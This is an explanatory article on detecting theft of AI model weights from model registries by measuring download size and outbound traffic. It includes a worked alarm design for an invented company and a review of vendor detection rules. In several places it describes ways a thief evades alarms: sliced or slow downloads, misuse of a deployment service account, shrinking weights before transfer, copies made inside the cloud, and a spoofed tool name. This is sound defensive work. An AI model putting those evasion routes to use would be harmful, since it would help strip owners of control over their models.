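# Detecting theft of AI model weights from model registries by download size and outbound traffic

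## What a model registry holds and what a download leaves in the logs

A model registry is the catalogue and file store from which an organisation's staff and systems fetch its trained AI models. Its most valuable contents are the models' weights, the numbers learned in training, which are stored in large files. Anyone who copies a model's weights and has its code can run it on other machines, outside the owner's control. This kind of theft is called exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of the systems that should hold it.

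Security teams look for exfiltration of weights mainly by measuring payload size and egress. Payload size is the number of bytes that a request returns, or that one account receives over a stated period. Egress is the network traffic that leaves a defined boundary, such as a data centre or a secured cluster. Both are promising signals because weights are far bigger than almost anything else people read from a registry.

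### Weights and the cost of losing them

Training a large model means repeatedly adjusting its numbers, called weights, using a huge body of text and other data. The finished weights are the product of everything the developer spent on training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, singled them out for this reason, citing reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids nearly all of that expense. According to RAND, running stolen weights also requires only computing power, which it priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the model's architecture, meaning the way its parts fit together. A thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

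Stealing a model's weights lets the thief avoid most of its safeguards. A company that sells access to a model can filter requests, keep records of conversations and suspend accounts because every request passes through its servers, but it can do none of this when the model runs on the thief's machines. If the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, the stolen copy will refuse them too, but whoever holds the weights can remove that behavior with further training. The owner also cannot recall a copy. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which a model among the most capable of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

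### How large the files are

Each weight (engineers also say "parameter") takes up a certain number of bits, and eight bits make a byte. So, approximately:

file size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes (TB) if each parameter is stored in 16 bits, 1 TB at 8 bits and 500 gigabytes (GB) at 4 bits. Companies rarely publish the file sizes of their closed models, but anyone can check this calculation against the files of open-weight models, which are available to download.

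The programmer and blogger Simon Willison's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at 1.6 trillion parameters and 865 GB. That is 0.54 bytes, or a little over 4 bits, per parameter. According to the specification that the hosting company FriendliAI reproduces, the "expert" parameters take 4 bits each and most of the others take 8. At 4 bits for every parameter, the model would take 800 GB. The larger parameters and the scaling factors that 4-bit formats need plausibly account for the other 65 GB. An August update kept almost the same ratio, with 1.7 trillion parameters in 893 GB, according to Willison's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* (2026).

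Kimi K3 is larger. Its developer reports 2.8 trillion parameters and a 4-bit format for the weights (Moonshot AI, 2026, *Kimi K3*), so the formula predicts at least 1.4 TB. The files total 1.56 TB (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Its predecessor, Kimi K2, had 1 trillion parameters in 958.52 GB (Willison, 2025, *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*), or almost one byte per parameter. K3 therefore has 2.8 times as many parameters as K2, but its files are only 1.6 times as large. A security team that sets a size threshold by parameter count alone will misjudge the file size, and a threshold that suited last year's model may not suit this year's.

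A thief can also shrink the weights by converting them to a smaller format. Red Hat's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025) is a version of Kimi K2 that stores each weight in 4 bits. Converting to 4 bits from a 16-bit format, the usual starting point, cuts the size on disk by about 75%. Someone with computing power inside the victim's network could do the same before moving anything out. RAND accordingly advised organisations to assume 4-bit weights when they calculate how much data a thief would have to move. Many current models are also mixtures of experts, which consist of many sub-networks and use only a few for each token (Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896). RAND suggested that part of such a model, perhaps a quarter, might already give a thief dangerous capabilities. It therefore advised treating the effective size as at least ten times smaller than the real one.

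For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that would mean planning for a theft of about 87 GB. RAND offered the discount as a margin for tricks nobody has found yet, and did not test whether a tenth of a model is worth stealing. Even 87 GB is far larger than ordinary registry traffic. The method fails for small models. A model with a billion parameters at 8 bits fits in 1 GB, which many employees move in a day without raising concern. RAND conceded that limits based on size may stop working if models that small ever become dangerous.

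### Catalogue and file store

A model registry has two parts, a catalogue and a file store. The catalogue holds each model's name, versions, description, configuration settings and file locations. Reading the catalogue without fetching the weights is called metadata access. The file store holds the weights, usually split into many files, because a single terabyte file is awkward to copy and to resume after a broken connection.

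DeepSeek's page for V4-Pro on Hugging Face, a public registry, lists five small files near the top, ranging from 170 bytes to 13.1 kilobytes (kB). They are followed by one file of 1.85 GB and dozens of 13.9 GB each. Dividing 865 GB by 13.9 GB gives about 62 of these larger pieces. Each is more than 700,000 times as large as the five small files combined, which total less than 18 kB. Hugging Face keeps the big files in a separate storage system, called Xet, and labels them as Xet files.

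A registry usually also has a few files between those extremes, such as the vocabulary file a model needs to turn text into tokens, which may be several megabytes. Ordinary reading rarely involves downloading anything close to a gigabyte. A person who spends all afternoon browsing the catalogue and opening every description and configuration file may download less data than one photograph contains.

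In a company's private registry, the catalogue is often a database and the file store a "bucket" on a cloud provider's storage service. The two may have separate permissions and logs. Someone who already knows where the files are can request them directly from the storage service without going through the catalogue, so the catalogue's logs may not show the request.

### One legitimate deployment, from lookup to download

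Suppose a company keeps a model of this size, 865 GB, in its private registry and wants to run it on a new machine. The company's deployment system downloads the model through a service account, which is an account used by software rather than a person. Because this account is allowed to read weight files, it is also a privileged account.

DeepSeek's page lists the commands for its own model, and they are short. One line tells vLLM, a program that runs language models on servers, to serve the model of a given name. Behind that line a longer sequence takes place:

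1. The deployment system starts the program on the new machine and hands it a credential. In one of DeepSeek's examples this is a secret token that the operator supplies in the start command.
2. The program asks the catalogue for the model by name and gets back the current version and a list of files.
3. It fetches the configuration, a few kilobytes, which contains such things as the number of layers and tells the program how to assemble the model.
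4. It requests the pieces of the weights from the file store, often several at once. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, all 865 GB arrive in about twelve minutes.
5. It writes the pieces to the machine's disk, loads them into the memory of the AI chips and begins to answer requests.

DeepSeek's example links the program to a cache folder on the host machine, so the disk copy from the last step is still there after a restart and the registry logs no new download. This leaves a complete second copy of the weights outside the registry. Theft of that copy would not show up in the registry's download figures, and outbound traffic from the serving machine may be the only sign of it.

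### The records it leaves

Four kinds of log can record activity in this deployment. Their names and exact fields vary by product, but each kind records much the same events in all of them.

| Log | What an entry typically contains | What the deployment leaves in it |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue log | Account, time, model and version, type of request | One lookup and a few small reads |
| File-store access log | Account or credential, time, file name, source address, bytes returned | About 62 large reads, 865 GB in total |
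| Identity log | Account, time, method of login, permissions granted, source address | A credential issued to the service account shortly before the first read |
| Flow record | The two ends of a connection, time, byte count | A burst of traffic from the file store to the new machine |

Payload size comes from the file-store access log, the only log that links an account to a file and a number of bytes. A download program may request a large file in slices, so one 13.9 GB file can appear as hundreds of smaller entries. An analyst who looks only for single huge requests would miss such a download. It is safer to add up the bytes each account downloads over an hour or a day.

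Flow records don't include the account, the file name or the content of a transfer, but they cover connections that don't involve the registry. In the deployment above, 865 GB moves from the file store to a machine inside the company's boundary, and nothing then leaves it. A thief would also have to send the weights from a machine inside the boundary to one outside, and that second transfer should appear in the flow records. Investigators would have to link the two transfers by times, machine addresses and byte counts. This evidence is circumstantial, and it is weaker if the thief waits a week or compresses the files between transfers.

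The identity log matters most when a thief uses a stolen credential, because the catalogue and file-store entries then look like those the deployment system produces. The only difference may be an unfamiliar source address or a login at a time when nobody had scheduled a deployment.

A company may not have these logs. The large public clouds record administrative changes, such as a new permission, by default, but customers have generally had to turn on logging of individual file reads and network flows themselves. The usual reason is volume, since a busy file store handles a vast number of reads and storing the entries costs money. Defaults vary by service and change over time, so a team has to check the settings of each store it cares about before a theft happens, because a log turned on afterward will have no record of it. Even when logging is on, entries may arrive late.

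Written standards can also omit download size. For its lowest security level, RAND asks for a log of which account accessed the weights and when. A log without byte counts could meet that description, but it would not show whether the account read a configuration file or downloaded the whole model.

### Fast theft and slow theft

How a theft looks in these logs depends on how fast the thief copies the weights. In a smash-and-grab theft, the thief copies them quickly and does little to hide it, hoping to finish before anyone can respond. Copying the 865 GB model takes about twelve minutes at 10 gigabits per second, just under two hours at 1 gigabit and about 19 hours at 100 megabits. The high byte counts are easy to spot.

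Slow exfiltration spreads the theft over days or months so that no single period looks unusual. Over 90 days, the same model requires 9.6 GB a day, which is less than one of its 62 pieces. The steady rate is below 1 megabit per second, and a video call can use more. This traffic may not stand out against a busy machine's baseline (the recorded normal behaviour with which analysts compare new activity), although the total is the same as in the fast case. Detecting it requires adding up traffic over long periods. For queries to a model, RAND recommends monitoring that combines many small sessions of one user, and also the activity of all users at a given time in case the attacker has many accounts. The same reasoning applies to downloads, but it requires keeping logs for months.

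The size of model weights rules out some ways of stealing them. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that nobody can memorise a terabyte or pass it on in conversation, as they could an idea, and that moving so much data covertly is hard. It lists the main network, the separate network that administrators use to manage the machines, and covert channels as ways out. Flow records from the main network alone would not cover the other two.

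### RAND's security levels and its advice on copies

RAND's 2024 report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, sorts defences into five security levels according to the attacker that a system can probably withstand. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, SL2 most opportunistic professional hackers, and SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should withstand most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, and SL5 most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Many AI companies and researchers now use these levels as shorthand.

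The central advice for a registry, given at SL2, is to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of systems with access controls and monitoring. RAND called this a prerequisite for many other forms of security. Download monitoring depends on it too, because an organisation can't measure downloads from a copy it doesn't know about. Weights should be kept on servers, never on laptops, and the organisation should either prevent stray copies or regularly search its network for them. In *Security*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, the speaker said that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected this to decline.

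At SL3, RAND would remove direct read access even for authorised staff, who would work with the weights only through restricted interfaces. Each full copy would need approval from several people, and no more than 20 people would be able to make one. These rules would help detection a lot, perhaps more than any refinement of thresholds. If every legitimate copy has an approval on file, an analyst can match downloads against approvals, and a bulk read without one is suspicious whatever its size. RAND also asks for automated detection of anomalies at this level, such as sharp increases in throughput, unusually long connections and jumps in the number of connections. Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

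The experts argued just as heatedly about caps on output. In one of RAND's examples, approved researchers may run any code they like on a secured server, but each may take out only 1 GB a month, and the number of such accounts is limited to around 50. One researcher would need 72 years to remove the 865 GB file. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need about 17 months, or less than two months if a tenth of the file were enough. The protection depends heavily on how many accounts an attacker can control, which may be part of why some experts considered such caps incredibly useful and others considered them ineffective.

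RAND's list of controls for weights includes isolated storage and a central inventory of models in production. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* calls for continuous monitoring of cloud systems and for backups of log data that nobody can alter, a sensible precaution when the thief may hold an administrator's account. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the five levels to the techniques behind AI progress. Those techniques are a much worse fit for the methods described here, because they exist in code, documents and people's heads, are hard to centralise, and can leak in a conversation that moves no data.

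In 2024 RAND wrote that no organisation could yet achieve SL5, the top security level. In August 2026 RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposed SL5 facilities for running trained models, with strict partitions and data diodes (devices that let data pass in one direction only), and said builders could construct them today with proven technologies. Such a facility would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Detailed design and prototyping have yet to begin.

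## An alarm on bulk downloads: a worked example

Larkfield, an invented company, has trained a model with 400 billion parameters. It stores each parameter in 2 bytes, so the weights take up 800 GB, which its registry holds as 160 files of 5 GB. An employee who browses the catalogue, reading descriptions and opening configuration files, downloads about 10 MB in a session, and a full copy of the model is 80,000 times as large.

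Larkfield also runs the model for customers on a large fleet of machines. Machines fail, demand changes and engineers try out new versions, so on an ordinary day the registry delivers 2,000 full copies to authorized people and systems. Most go to the deployment system's service account. All these figures are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

With a ratio of 80,000 to 1, almost any sensible threshold will separate reading about the model from downloading its weights, but it is much harder to separate a theft from the 2,000 downloads that look just like one.

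### Four measures of a download

The simplest alarm uses bytes per request and fires when a single response exceeds, say, 1 GB. Nothing in the catalogue comes near that size, and every weight file is five times as large. Even this alarm is better than counting requests, because a catalogue session can involve several hundred small requests, while a thief who asks for whole files needs only 160.

But this alarm misses files downloaded in slices. At 8 MB a slice, each of Larkfield's files takes 625 requests and the whole model takes 100,000. No response is as large as one catalogue session, so the 1 GB alarm never fires. The thief may not have intended to avoid the alarm, since an ordinary tool's default settings could be enough to slice the files this way.

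Larkfield therefore adds up the bytes that each account received over the last 24 hours and sets the threshold at 100 GB, an eighth of the model. (RAND's advice to treat the effective size as a tenth of the real one would make it 80 GB.) The total is the same whether the thief uses 160 requests or 100,000. The 24-hour window has to roll, so the system recalculates the total as entries arrive and drops those older than a day. If the total reset at midnight, a thief could take 99 GB just before and 99 GB just after. The deployment account receives 1.6 million GB a day and would always exceed the threshold, so Larkfield keeps a separate total for each machine receiving data through that account.

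A byte total doesn't show whether an account downloaded many files or the same file repeatedly. For example, a nightly network test that downloads the same 5 GB file 40 times would receive 200 GB, twice the threshold, but only one of the model's 160 files. If a connection breaks when a download is 90% complete and the program starts again from the beginning, the log records 1.52 TB for a single copy. To correct for repeats, Larkfield also calculates the share of the model's distinct files that the account has fetched, which is under 1% for the network test and 100% for a full copy. The alarm now requires at least 20 different files as well as 100 GB.

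The safer way to measure how much of the model an account has fetched is to record which parts of each file it has received and count each part once. If any read counted as fetching a file, a tool that read only the first few kilobytes of each file to check its contents would appear to have taken all 160. Larkfield can also use the share fetched to set thresholds for its other models. A 30 GB model could never trip a 100 GB alarm, but an alarm set at an eighth of the model would go off at just under 4 GB. Because a record of files fetched takes up little space, Larkfield can keep it for months, which is long enough to reveal a slow download. An account that took two files a day would stay far below 100 GB in any 24 hours but would have the full set on day 80.

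None of this takes account of who is downloading. A complete copy is routine for the deployment system and bizarre for someone in the legal department. Deviation from the baseline corrects for that, and one common way to express it is

deviation = (today's total − average daily total) ÷ standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how much the account's total usually varies from day to day. Take an engineer who receives 15 MB on an average day, with a standard deviation of 10 MB. For this account, 100 GB is about 10,000 standard deviations above normal. Now take the deployment account, with an average of 2,000 copies a day and a standard deviation of 150 copies. One extra copy moves it by 0.007 standard deviations, which nobody would notice. A thief who has stolen the deployment system's credential can hide in its traffic.

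So Larkfield also checks whether the receiving machine is on the deployment schedule, and treats it as unexpected if it isn't, even if the account is ordinary. The table shows how the measures apply to six kinds of activity.

| Activity | Largest response | Total in 24 hours | Distinct weight files | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer reads the catalogue | 4 MB | 10 MB | 0 of 160 | Normal |
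| Thief uses the engineer's account, whole files | 5 GB | 800 GB | 160 of 160 | Far above |
| Thief uses the engineer's account, small slices | 8 MB | 800 GB | 160 of 160 | Far above |
| Network test fetches one file 40 times | 5 GB | 200 GB | 1 of 160 | Normal |
| Deployment system starts a scheduled machine | 5 GB | 800 GB | 160 of 160 | Normal |
| Thief uses the deployment account on another machine | 5 GB | 800 GB | 160 of 160 | Normal for the account, unexpected machine |

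The last two rows differ only in the machine that runs the download, and they become identical if the thief uses a scheduled machine. An attacker can also raise an account's downloads gradually, shifting its baseline until a large total looks normal. A thief with ten employees' accounts could take 16 files with each, or 80 GB per account, without reaching the threshold on any of them. Larkfield can narrow this last gap by also adding up the distinct files that all its human users fetch, which is practical only because the sum no longer includes the deployment system's traffic.

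### Caches, partial updates and copies inside the cloud

All four measures depend on the often false assumption that the bytes the registry sends to an account are the data the account ends up with.

A machine that restarts from its local cache receives nothing from the registry, or only a few kilobytes to confirm the version. Companies also run shared caches. If 50 of Larkfield's machines in one data centre use a shared cache, the registry logs one 800 GB download under the cache's account instead of 50 downloads. That leaves fewer legitimate downloads to rule out, but the cache then needs its own log and alarm to catch a thief who copies from it.

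Some transfer systems split files into chunks and use a short fingerprint of each chunk to send only those the receiver doesn't already have. Suppose Larkfield releases a version in which 5% of the chunks are new. A machine with the old version would need to download only 40 GB to have the complete new model. A thief who stole the old version last year would also need only 40 GB, which is well below the threshold.

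The reduction in transfer size depends on how the versions differ. Further training of a whole model tends to change most of its numbers slightly, so few chunks match and the transfer is close to 800 GB again. The reduction is largest when the developer leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the changes in a separate small file, as is common in fine-tuning. Larkfield can log the full size of the version each account obtained alongside the number of bytes sent. An alarm on the full size would catch the 40 GB theft, but it would also fire for machines that are only updating.

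A copy made inside a cloud provider's storage service is harder to detect with these measures. The user sends a short command, and the provider copies the data from one bucket to another. The account may receive only a confirmation of a few hundred bytes while 800 GB arrives in somebody else's bucket. An alarm on payload size has to detect copy commands and count the size of the copied file, or it will classify the theft of the whole model as metadata access.

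### Six alerts a day

On its own, the 100 GB rule raises an alert for each of the 2,000 legitimate downloads. If an analyst needs ten minutes to check an alert, that comes to 333 hours of work a day, or more than 40 people on eight-hour shifts, which is too much to sustain.

Larkfield restricts the alarm to downloads by people and downloads to unexpected machines. This excludes nearly all of the deployment system's downloads and leaves six false alerts a day. Typical causes would be a researcher copying the model for an experiment, or a replacement machine that somebody forgot to add to the schedule. The false-alarm rate is now 6 in 2,000 legitimate downloads, or 0.3%.

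The picture changes once the rarity of theft enters the calculation. Precision is the share of alerts that are real thefts:

precision = alerts caused by thefts ÷ all alerts

Suppose one theft occurs in 1,000 days and the alarm catches every theft. Over that period, Larkfield's analysts receive 6,000 false alerts and one true one, so precision is 1 in 6,001, or about 0.017%. Making the alarm more sensitive can't improve precision, because it already catches every theft. If it caught only 70% of thefts, precision would be about 1 in 8,600, which is not much worse. Halving the false alerts would double precision.

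Stefan Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), made this argument about intrusion detection in general. The base rate is how common something is before any test, and the fallacy is to forget it when interpreting a result. His introductory example is a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy are so numerous that 1% of them far outnumber the sick. In symbols, with "theft" for the disease and "alert" for the positive result, the rule is

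P(theft | alert) = P(theft) × P(alert | theft) ÷ [P(theft) × P(alert | theft) + P(no theft) × P(alert | no theft)]

where P(theft | alert) means the probability of a theft given an alert. For Larkfield, P(theft) is one in 2 million downloads, P(alert | theft) is 1 and P(alert | no theft) is 0.003. The result is again about 0.00017.

Axelsson imagined a small office network that produced a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, and grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 events, about two thirds of alarms would be real. With one false alarm per 1,000 events, there would be 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms would be real. He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits an intrusion detector's performance far more than its ability to recognise intrusions does. In the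 few published tests, he found that several systems, including all the anomaly detectors (which flag whatever is unusual), had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times higher than he required. Some of the other systems came close to the required rate.

His office had two intrusions a day. Larkfield's base rate of one theft in 2 million downloads is 40 times lower than his rate of one intrusion in 50,000 events. An alert at Larkfield would be as likely true as false only if the alarm gave no more than one false alert in 1,000 days.

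Axelsson called his own base rates subjective, and Larkfield's figure of one theft in 1,000 days is no better founded. A company that has never detected a theft of weights doesn't know whether there were none or it missed some. But the conclusion holds even if the figure is far off. If thefts were ten times as common, precision would still be only about 1 in 600.

Judged by the hours it takes, the alarm is worth having despite its low precision. Six alerts a day at ten minutes each take an hour, so it takes 1,000 hours over 1,000 days to catch one theft of a model that may have cost tens of millions of dollars to train. But Axelsson believed that operators who see mostly false alarms soon learn to ignore all of them, even when there are few enough to investigate properly. He had no experiments on security staff to support this and relied on studies of operators in settings such as power stations,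 paper mills and ships. It is still a reasonable fear, because an analyst at Larkfield could check more than 20,000 alerts in ten years and see only three or four thefts.

The most promising remedy is to reduce the number of alerts the analyst must judge. If several people had to approve each full copy, as RAND proposes, software could match alerts against approvals. If matching explained 99% of the false alerts, 60 would remain over 1,000 days and precision would rise to 1 in 61. Matching would not help against a thief who obtained an approval by deception or used an approved copy. Erbacher (2022) argued in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that false positives deserve the same depth of analysis as true ones. At Larkfield, such analysis might reveal that half the false alerts come from one team's weekly experiment, which the company could move to a scheduled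 machine.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same difficulty, that acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, but proposes policies that set a waiting time before anyone acts. Waiting seems a poor fit for downloads of weights. At 10 gigabits per second, Larkfield's alarm could fire after 80 seconds at the earliest, and the copy would be complete in under eleven minutes. Looking immediately for a second signal, such as a matching rise in outbound traffic, makes more sense.

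### What published rules measure

Security companies and cloud providers publish many ready-made alerts for data theft. Few of them measure bytes.

Splunk, which sells software for searching logs, has the rule with the most directly relevant name, *Ollama Possible Model Exfiltration Data Leakage*. Ollama is a program for running AI models on one's own machines. According to its description, the rule detects repeated queries to the addresses where Ollama provides model names, settings and configuration, and treats several attempts in 15 minutes as the sign of theft. It would therefore detect access to metadata, not to the weights.

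The search itself, however, keeps entries in Ollama's log where the server took more than 55 seconds to respond, and groups them by 15-minute period, source and address requested. It has no filter for the metadata addresses, no minimum number of attempts and no byte count. Requests for a model's settings normally finish in far less than 55 seconds, so the search would miss most of the activity in the description. It could also easily fire when a slow machine takes a minute to write a long answer. Response time is also a bad substitute for download size. One of Larkfield's 5 GB files takes 40 seconds to download at 1 gigabit per second and 4 seconds at 10, so a thief downloading it at either speed would stay under the limit.

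The rule also has smaller faults. It grades an alert as high severity if the average response time is above 50 seconds, but every entry that reaches the grading step is already above 55, so the medium and low grades can never occur. The alert's message gives the average response time where the number of attempts should be. Splunk labels the rule experimental, leaves it off by default and shows its automated tests as failing. Splunk also warns that dashboards, health checks and inventory tools may trigger the rule.

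The rule belongs to Splunk's collection *Suspicious Ollama Activities*, which describes attackers who begin with harmless-looking requests and then try to extract weights. Another security company, Elastic, has a rule that does not depend on size, published on detection.fyi as *Ollama API Accessed from External Network*. It fires when Ollama accepts a connection from outside the organisation, because Ollama has no login of its own and anyone who can reach it may be able to steal the model. This is probably the better test for a machine that should never accept outside connections.

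Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells an alert for unusual reads from its storage service, S3. AWS's *GuardDuty S3 Protection finding types* lists the factors that its machine-learning model tracks, including the user, the location, the type of request, the bucket and the number of requests, but not the number of bytes. For Larkfield, the number of requests would be unreliable, since the same theft takes 160 requests or 100,000 depending on the download program. The alert might well catch an engineer who had never opened the bucket before. It would have little evidence of a theft if the thief used the deployment account from its usual location. In a separate description of GuardDuty's baselines, AWS sorts an account's expected behaviour into frequent (daily or weekly), infrequent (a few times a month) and rare, so a researcher who copies the model every few months would look unusual each time.

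AWS log entries for S3 include a field for bytes transferred out, so customers can count them. The best-known ready-made search on these logs, Patel's *AWS Exfiltration via Anomalous GetObject API Activity* (2024), doesn't use that field. The Splunk rule checks for unusual numbers of read requests by each user in ten-minute periods.

Microsoft comes closest to Larkfield's design. Its *Alerts for Azure Storage* lists an alert for unusually large extractions, with one version for the quantity of data and another for the number of files. Both versions compare the extraction with recent activity on the same storage container, Microsoft's term for a bucket, so a theft is easier to detect in a container with few downloads. If Larkfield keeps its model in one container that delivers 2,000 copies a day, a stolen copy adds 0.05% to the total and will probably pass unnoticed, unless the software also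 breaks the total down by account. If the container holds only an unreleased model that two people download each day, a third copy raises the total by 50%. Larkfield would do well to store models that few people need in a different container from the model that everybody downloads.

Palo Alto Networks' *Azure uncommon increase in API request sizes* (2026) measures request size for each user or program, though for Microsoft's office software rather than a file store. It builds a baseline over 30 days and then tests ten-minute periods. The company rates its severity as "informational", and rates *Microsoft 365 storage services exfiltration activity* (2026), which covers downloads of office files, as only "low". It presumably expects most of these alerts to be harmless, as one would expect from the base-rate argument.

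Two more rules concern AzCopy, Microsoft's tool for copying files to and from its cloud. Datadog's *Anomalous volume of Azure Storage downloads requests from AzCopy user agent* counts download requests. Elastic's *Azure Storage Blob Retrieval via AzCopy* fires the first time someone uses the tool with a particular kind of access token to read from a storage account. Size matters in Elastic's rule only after the alert, when the instructions reproduced in detection.fyi's *Azure Storage Blob Retrieval via AzCopy* recommend that analysts check the size of the responses for signs of bulk download. That division of labour is sensible, but a thief can avoid both rules by changing the name that the download program reports or by using a different program.

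Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* puts reading a file and reading its metadata in the same class of event. The security company Mitiga found that a single event name, "Object Get", covered reading a file, downloading it, copying it to an outside organisation and looking up its creation date, so investigators could not tell which had happened. Google replied that it didn't consider this a vulnerability but accepted that the logs could be better. After working with Google, Mitiga compiled a list of checks, including one for unusual numbers of these events from one account in a short time, which again counts requests. The current documentation describes a field that names the destination bucket when someone copies a file, which partly solves the problem.

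Google records download sizes in a separate usage log. Google Cloud's *Usage logs & storage logs* lists fields for the bytes sent in each response, the file name and the requester's network address, but none for the account. To calculate bytes per account, Larkfield would have to match this log to the audit log by time, file and address. Audit entries arrive within seconds, but Google typically writes the usage log 15 minutes after the end of each hour, so a copy that takes eleven minutes could finish an hour before its size appears in either log. Google Cloud lists two ready-made log-based detections for its storage service, and both concern changes to security settings.

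Many of these rules carry a label from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. The labels differ even for similar thefts. Datadog's rule refers to T1530, the collection of data from cloud storage. Splunk's Ollama rule refers to T1048, which covers sending data out by a different protocol from the one the attacker uses to control the victim's machines. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre linked to MITRE, matches Microsoft's alert to T1537, the transfer of data to another cloud account. It rates the alert's detection of that technique as "partial", which is a judgement about coverage, not a measured rate. ATT&CK also has an entry, T1030, for sending data in pieces small enough to stay under an alarm's threshold. MITRE's companion catalogue for attacks on AI systems, ATLAS, covers the theft of a model's files under "Exfiltration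 via Cyber Means". These entries give defenders a common vocabulary but don't set thresholds for alarms.

Splunk, AWS and Microsoft publish no detection rates with the alerts described here. The nearest thing to field data comes from Vela, Steele and colleagues at Microsoft, who counted the storage alerts the company's customers receive. Alerts for an unusual amount of data made up 3.3% of the total in software firms and 2.2% in finance. The most common alert, for access by an unusual application, averaged 1,300 a month across industries. The count does not include how many alerts were thefts, so nobody can calculate precision from it.

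A company can get some of these numbers itself. It can run a rule on last month's logs and count the false alerts the rule would have raised. To estimate the detection rate, it can have trusted staff stage thefts by copying the model to a secure machine in various ways, such as in small slices, from a cache or with the deployment account. A precise estimate takes many trials. If Larkfield staged 20 thefts and caught all 20, it could be 95% confident only that the alarm catches at least 86% of thefts like those, and it would have learned little about methods its staff hadn't thought to try.

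## Linking privileged access to outbound traffic: a worked investigation

At 02:05 one night, one of Larkfield's six daily alerts goes off. An engineer's account is downloading the model to a research machine, and by 02:15 the machine has all 160 files. The engineer may be preparing an overnight experiment, or somebody else may be using the engineer's password. The registry's logs would look the same either way, so the machine's outbound traffic is more informative. If the 800 GB stay where they are, Larkfield has an extra copy to delete. If 100 GB or more leaves the machine for an outside address within 24 hours, the download could be the first step in a theft.

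### Joining the logs

The file-store access log records downloads to the research machine but not where the files went next, and flow records contain no accounts or file names, so the analyst has to match account, machine and time across several logs.

| Time | Log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 01:52 | Identity log | The engineer's account logs in to the research machine and obtains a credential for the file store |
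| 02:04 to 02:15 | File-store access log | A program using that credential reads 160 weight files, 800 GB in total, from address 10.20.4.17 |
| 02:04 | Address-assignment log | The research machine holds address 10.20.4.17 |
| 03:10 | Flow record | The machine starts sending to one outside address at 1 gigabit per second |
| 03:23 | Flow records | The total sent since 02:04 passes 102 GB |

The join starts with the account. Each file-store entry includes a credential, and the identity log shows which login produced it. Then comes the machine. Many networks lend out addresses for a few hours or days, so the analyst has to look up which machine held 10.20.4.17 at 02:04, which may not be the one that holds it in the morning. Finally, the software adds up everything that machine sends to outside addresses in the 24 hours after the first read. Waiting for the last read would be a mistake, because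 a thief can send off finished files while the rest are still arriving. The rule is

linked alert = download alert, followed within 24 hours by outbound traffic at least 100 GB above the machine's usual daily total

where the usual total is the median of the last 14 days. For this machine it is 2 GB.

Small logging faults can ruin the result. If one log uses local time and another uses universal time, the upload may seem to come before the download. If two routers report the same connection, a 50 GB transfer may be counted as 100 GB. A router that reports a connection only when it closes would report this one at 04:57, after the whole model had left. Routers can also issue interim records for long connections. *Scalable architecture for online prioritization of cyber threats* (Pierazzi, Apruzzese and colleagues, 2017) mentions a refresh every two minutes. With that setting, Larkfield would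 have its linked alert by about 03:25, with more than 85% of the model not yet sent.

### What the second signal is worth

Larkfield's download alarm raised 6,000 false alerts in 1,000 days, against one theft. If 1 in 200 of the harmless downloads happens to precede a large rise in outbound traffic, the join reduces the 6,000 to 30. It will also miss some thefts. If it catches 80% of them, the expected number of true alerts over the period is 0.8, and

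precision = 0.8 ÷ (30 + 0.8) ≈ 2.6%

The join raised precision roughly 156-fold, from about 0.017%. Linked alerts arrive about once a month, so an analyst has time to spend a whole day on each one.

Nearly all of the gain comes from how much more often outbound traffic rises after a theft than after a harmless download. It rises after 80% of thefts but only 0.5% of harmless downloads, a ratio of 160. A rise therefore changes the odds of theft from 1 in 6,000 to about 1 in 38, a precision of 2.6%. If traffic rose after every theft, precision would reach only 3.2%. Halving the rate for harmless downloads to 0.25% would raise it to 5.1%. Axelsson's point about false alarms therefore applies at this stage too.

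The thefts that the join misses still set off the original download alarm, so Larkfield should use the join to decide which alerts to open first and keep spending an hour a day on the rest. If it discarded every alert without a matching rise in outbound traffic, it would miss a fifth of the thefts it could have caught.

The 1 in 200 rate is an assumption. Larkfield gets about 180 false alerts a month, and at that rate it would expect about one of them to have a matching rise in outbound traffic. If it checked a month of logs and found none, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 60, which would mean 100 false linked alerts in 1,000 days and a precision of 0.8%. A year of logs would contain about eleven matches, enough for a rough estimate.

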